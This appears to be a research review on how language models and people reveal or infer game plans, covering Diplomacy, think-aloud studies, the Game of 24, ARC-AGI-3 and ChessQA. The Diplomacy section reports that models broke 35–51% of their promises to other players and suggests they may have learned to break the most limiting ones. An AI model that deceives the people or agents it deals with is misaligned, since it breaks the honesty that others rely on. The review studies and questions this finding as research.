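General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score combined years survived and supply centres held, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi K2 40.6, while the small Gemma 3 12B averaged 29.4.

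Negotiating didn't necessarily help the stronger models. Without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relationships had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that OpenAI's earlier o1 did worse when negotiation was allowed. All these results measure how well models win, and no human players took part in Duffy and colleagues' games.

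Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out the promises that four of the models made in eight games each, and to judge whether the next orders kept them. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises on average. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues think the models may have learned to break the promises that would limit them most.

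At least some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The models often wrote support orders incorrectly, and the game software rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders in the main tests. A model that tried to help its ally but got the order wrong could look as if it had betrayed that ally. The check on GPT-4o's judgments doesn't rule out such errors, because it only compared GPT-4o with itself at different settings. The models kept private diaries during the games, and comparing a promise with the model's diary from the same time would help distinguish lies from mistakes, much as the human players' labels do.

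Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to label human messages for eight tactics, such as apologising, giving compliments and discussing a planned move. Simple prediction programs using these labels were about 61% accurate at predicting whether a player would gain supply centres, compared with 50% for a baseline that always gave the more common answer. But an honest plan and a false one get the same label, so the study doesn't test whether the model can tell them apart.

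*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a September 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, concludes that tests of how well AI plays games are much better established than tests of how well it models players. Diplomacy fits that description, since none of these newer studies had a leading model predict a human player's orders or judge whether a human player was lying.

The 2020 dataset would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could stop each conversation just after a promise, ask a current model whether the sender meant it and what the sender will order, and compare the answers with the sender's label and the real orders. Sincere promises that the player later broke would be especially useful, because a model that only looks for suspicious offers would get them wrong. But the messages have been public for six years, and a current model may have seen the labels during training,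 so a convincing test would probably need some new games.

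## Players who explain themselves

The Diplomacy players who labelled their own messages told researchers only whether each one was a lie. Players can reveal much more in a think-aloud study, where they say whatever comes to mind as they play. White might say, "Queen next to the king, rook takes, knight mates. But I promised not to give up the queen." An observer who hears this knows that White saw the checkmate and why White turned it down, but could not learn either from the retreat alone.

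Researchers can also ask White after the game, which doesn't interrupt play, but by then White knows the result and may have forgotten the details. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who spoke while making a decision generally produced more separate remarks than people who explained it afterwards, and these remarks gave more insight into the steps of the decision.

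### Do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting such reports. They reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's opinions or behaviour without their noticing. In one, people wrote an essay against their own view, believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions moved towards the essay. But when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion then too.

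People may also fail to report a change that shows in their behaviour. In one study, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of them while hearing a steady beat that they took for their own heartbeat. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, but when asked directly, they didn't describe themselves as less afraid. Similarly, a chess player might become more cautious after a bad loss and never mention it.

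Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own behaviour often judge what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than remembering what did. Such explanations are right only when the real cause is also an obvious one.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people for the wrong thing. In their account, people can reliably report what they are paying attention to at the moment. Someone who mutters "sixteen plus three" is speaking a thought that is already in words. Describing a knight's route means putting a picture into words, which takes some effort but no new reasoning about the game. But to give a reason for every move, the player may have to work out something they would not otherwise have thought about. This can change how they play, and the reason may be a guess.

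Ericsson and Simon also explain why specific reports are better evidence than general ones. If researchers ask players whether they had a subgoal, a "yes" proves little, because anyone could say it. But if a player immediately names a specific subgoal that fits the problem and the other evidence, it is hard to see how they could have named it without having had it.

The two positions can be reconciled in games. White thinks about the bet while rejecting the checkmate, so a think-aloud report should capture it. A motive such as caution may never come to mind as a thought, since the sacrifice may simply look unattractive. Think-aloud reports should therefore work better for plans and constraints than for motives. If White says afterwards, "I just didn't see it", researchers could compare that claim with an estimate of how far ahead White usually looks. The Lichess study made such estimates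 for groups of players.

The dispute also affects how researchers should score language models. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, players' explanations after a game are weak ground truth for their motives, and a model that predicts those explanations correctly may only be repeating the players' mistakes.

### From speech to a graph

Think-aloud studies used to be very small because researchers had to transcribe and interpret every recording by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to do most of this work. They recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24. Of these, 640 thought aloud while working on ten problems each, with up to three minutes per problem, and the other 60 played without being asked to speak.

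A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model translated each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers still available, and each arrow is a calculation that turns one set into another. If the player names a subgoal, an arrow runs backwards from 24 to that subgoal.

The following example is invented, but it follows these coding rules. The player has the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 9.

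| Step | What the player says | What goes into the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Nine plus seven is sixteen." | {2, 3, 7, 9} → {2, 3, 16} |
| 2 | "Plus three, nineteen." | {2, 3, 16} → {2, 19} |
| 3 | "Plus two, twenty-one. No." | {2, 19} → {21} |
| 4 | "Three eights are twenty-four. Can I get a three and an eight?" | Subgoal: {24} back to {3, 8} |
| 5 | "Sixteen divided by two is eight!" | {2, 3, 16} → {3, 8} |
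| 6 | "Times three." | {3, 8} → {24} |

The player then enters (9 + 7) ÷ 2 × 3. That answer contains steps 1, 5 and 6, but not the dead end or the subgoal. To build the graph, the model has to infer that "plus three" continues from sixteen, and that the player returns to an earlier set of numbers in step 5.

To measure how much two coders disagreed, Wurgaft and colleagues counted the points and arrows that would have to change to make the coders' graphs identical, then divided by the size of the graphs to get a distance. This example has six points and six arrows, for a size of 12. If a second coder missed the subgoal, the graphs would differ by one arrow, and the distance would be 1/12, or 0.08. If the second coder left out the dead end, two points and two arrows would be missing, and the distance would be 4/12, or 0.33.

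Two of the researchers and seven language models coded the same 50 transcripts. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the agreement between models and people as moderate. Every model agreed with the two researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped considerably for the best three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Current models would probably come closer, because all seven models are now old and, unlike the researchers, could not see a drawing of each graph.

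Coding the 4,947 usable recordings by hand would have taken 816 hours at the researchers' pace. Claude coded them in less than two hours for $74.

However, errors in the coding can affect the conclusions. In Claude's graphs, players who set one subgoal solved 65% of the problems, compared with 53% for players who set none. This pattern was weaker or not statistically significant in the graphs from the other two models, which made more errors.

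### What the speech leaves out

People don't say everything they think, even when reminded to. Nearly one in five of the original recordings contained nothing relevant to the problem. This limits what we can infer from one of the study's results. Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, and 47% of those who failed had never tried division. Wurgaft and colleagues infer that many players didn't consider it. That is plausible, and the typed answers alone could not have shown it, but some players may have considered division without saying so.

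Speaking seems to have slowed people down slightly. Those told to speak took an average of 125.1 seconds per problem, compared with 117.7 for those who weren't. They solved 49% of the problems, while the other group solved 53% of the same ones. The difference in success could have been due to chance, and the same problems were hard for both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite an analysis of 94 earlier studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

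Extracting a plan that a player has stated is much easier than inferring one from the moves. Almost nobody would ask "Can I get a three and an eight?" without having that subgoal, whereas adding nine and seven could be the start of many plans or of none. The coder has to understand the player's words but rarely has to choose between explanations. The player also has no opponent to mislead. Agreement with human coders therefore measures how well a model understands what players said, not whether it could have inferred the subgoal if the player had said nothing.

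### Learning an unknown game aloud

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people who had to discover a game's rules and goal, which players of the Game of 24 already know. The people played ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games on coloured grids that come without instructions. The dataset, from October 2026, contains 144 successful runs by 64 people across 25 games, with 136,876 actions matched to speech. A reminder to speak appeared whenever a player had been silent for about ten seconds.

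Actions in these games are often ambiguous. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who keeps pushing an object may be running an experiment, carrying out a solution or acting on a mistaken belief. What the player says can show which it is. In one game, a player guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it and checked where the character ended up. Later, after arriving somewhere unexpected, the player tried other patterns and proposed that the character's size might matter.

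To compare people with language models, the researchers also collected 250 published model runs on the same games. Most of the comparisons use 119 successful runs by Claude and GPT models inside systems that helped them remember, plan or test their ideas. The models' written reasoning and notes took the place of speech. The researchers listed 354 game rules, such as "clicking a green support removes it", and identified when each player recognised a rule, what each stretch of play was for, and which mistakes the player corrected.

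| What was compared | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose, as a share of all actions** | | |
| Pursuing a goal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both at once | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| **Type of information-gathering** | | |
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Several of these together | 0.1% | 35.5% |

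Liu and colleagues conclude that people explore without a particular hypothesis more often than models do. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because more than a third of the models' information-gathering is classed as mixed. If all of those stretches included some exploration without a hypothesis, the models' total would be 46.2%, higher than the human figure.

People also described rules more loosely. Half of the human runs contained a rough description that left out details, compared with 14.3% of the model runs. One person said that an enemy followed the player's path, without mentioning its delay, and used this to plan a detour. A model gave the exact coordinates and round-trip length of a patrolling enemy in another part of the same game. This may reflect a difference in thinking or only in reporting, since few people would recite coordinates while playing, and a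 model may write them down because it needs them later.

The counts of mistakes have a similar problem. The researchers found 15 false conclusions about the rules in the human runs, of which people corrected 73%, and 593 in the model runs, of which models corrected 76%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' count is higher partly because models write out their beliefs as explicit claims, which makes their mistakes easier to find. People also seemed to recognise a rule much later, on average 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for the models, but some people may have understood the rule well before they mentioned it.

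The human runs include only completed games, so they leave out how people explored when they failed. The models also differed in how much computation they used and how much of their reasoning was public. Liu and colleagues therefore present the comparison as descriptive.

### Did a model infer anyone's plan?

The study came closest to this in its labelling. GPT-5.6 Sol received the actions and the speech, and classified each stretch of play as pursuing a goal, gathering information or both. One of the researchers checked 30 of these labels and found them all correct. The model also identified when players first recognised a rule, and 97 of 100 checked labels were correct.

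These are good results for a labelling tool, but a model with 95% accuracy would get 30 out of 30 about one time in five. The categories are also very broad. They can show that a player is pursuing a goal without identifying the goal or how the player means to reach it. The model could also usually rely on what the player said.

Sometimes a player reacted only with an interjection, and the model had to infer from the later actions what the player had understood. This is closer to inferring a hidden plan, but the researchers didn't score these cases separately. They also didn't test whether a model could infer a plan from the actions alone.

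### Comments written after a chess game

Chess has a huge supply of explanations written afterwards. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) uses some of them in a test of 3,500 questions. In 400 of the questions, the model receives a position, the move just played and four human comments, and has to choose the comment that belongs to that move.

The comments come from annotated games. Wen and colleagues kept those with at least five words and at least one chess term, such as "fork" or "outpost". A language model replaced the players' names with "White" and "Black", and then removed comments that were too general or unrelated to the move. The questions come in four versions with different wrong answers:

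- random comments from other games
- comments that share a chess term with the right one
- comments about the same type of piece at the same stage of a game
- comments that are close in overall meaning, as measured by a language model

A model can probably answer some of these questions by matching words to the board. If White moves a rook in an endgame and only one comment mentions a white rook, the model can choose that comment without knowing why the move was good. Wrong answers about the same piece at the same stage of the game block this shortcut, but a comment may still name a square that is relevant in only one of the positions. A comment from a famous game may also have been in the model's training text.

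Lichess' blog post about the study, *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, reports that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode chose the right comment 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It chose the right evaluation of a position only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This gap makes it more likely that many comments can be matched without a deep understanding of the position, though some may describe simple tactics that GPT-5 did understand. Wen and colleagues didn't report a control in which the model sees the four comments without the board.

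The test also doesn't require a model to infer what the player was thinking. Most annotators are outsiders, and one who didn't know about White's bet would probably write that White had missed a checkmate. ChessQA would count that comment as the right answer.

A limited search found no newer scores on these commentary questions, but models have become much better at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own model, QUEEN, reaches 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games. QUEEN connects a chess network, which plays very well but can't explain its moves, to a small language model that learns to put the network's knowledge into words.

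QUEEN explains the move it recommends. In White's position, it would presumably recommend the queen sacrifice and explain the checkmate, which wouldn't help an observer understand why White retreated. Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by the strength of the moves, success on puzzles and the coherence of the text. None of these measures shows whether an explanation gives the real reason for the model's choice. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same doubt about people's explanations. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) evaluates commentary written by language models for factual errors.

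### Measuring what the words add

To find out how much a player's words help, researchers could give a model the same games in four versions:

| What the model receives | What its score shows | Studies that tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | How much it can infer from play | CLIPS |
| Words only | How much the words reveal without the moves | CLIPS and, nearly, the Game of 24 |
| Moves and words | Whether the two work better together | CLIPS and ARC-AGI-3 |
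| Moves with words from another game | Whether it matters what the words say | None |

CLIPS, the program that inferred goals in the gem puzzles, did better with both moves and a request than with either alone, but its players were scripted. In the Game of 24, the models worked mainly from the transcript, though they also saw the starting numbers, the answer and the time taken. The ARC-AGI-3 study gave its model both moves and words, but didn't test another version for comparison. ChessQA uses comments from other games only as wrong answer choices.

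The test needs the version with mismatched words because extra text can help a model for reasons unrelated to its content. Suppose a model identifies 40% of plans from the moves alone and 60% when it also gets the player's words. If it still scores 55% with someone else's words, most of the gain came from something other than the explanation, such as a prompt that led it to reason for longer. If its score falls to 25%, it uses the words but relies on them even when they contradict the moves. The mismatched words should come from another person at a similar stage of the same game, since a model could easily reject a remark about a bishop in a game without bishops.

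The ground truth must also come from a source other than what players say. In the Game of 24 and ARC-AGI-3 studies, the labels came largely from the players' own words, so scoring a model against them would bias the test in favor of those words. Researchers could instead assign players a secret goal or rule, or score the model on predicting what the player does next.

The second option is already possible with the ARC-AGI-3 recordings. Researchers could stop a recording just after a player states a plan, give a model one of the four versions, and ask it to predict the player's next ten actions. Some predictions would be wrong because the player changed the plan or pressed the wrong key, so other people should make the same predictions for comparison.
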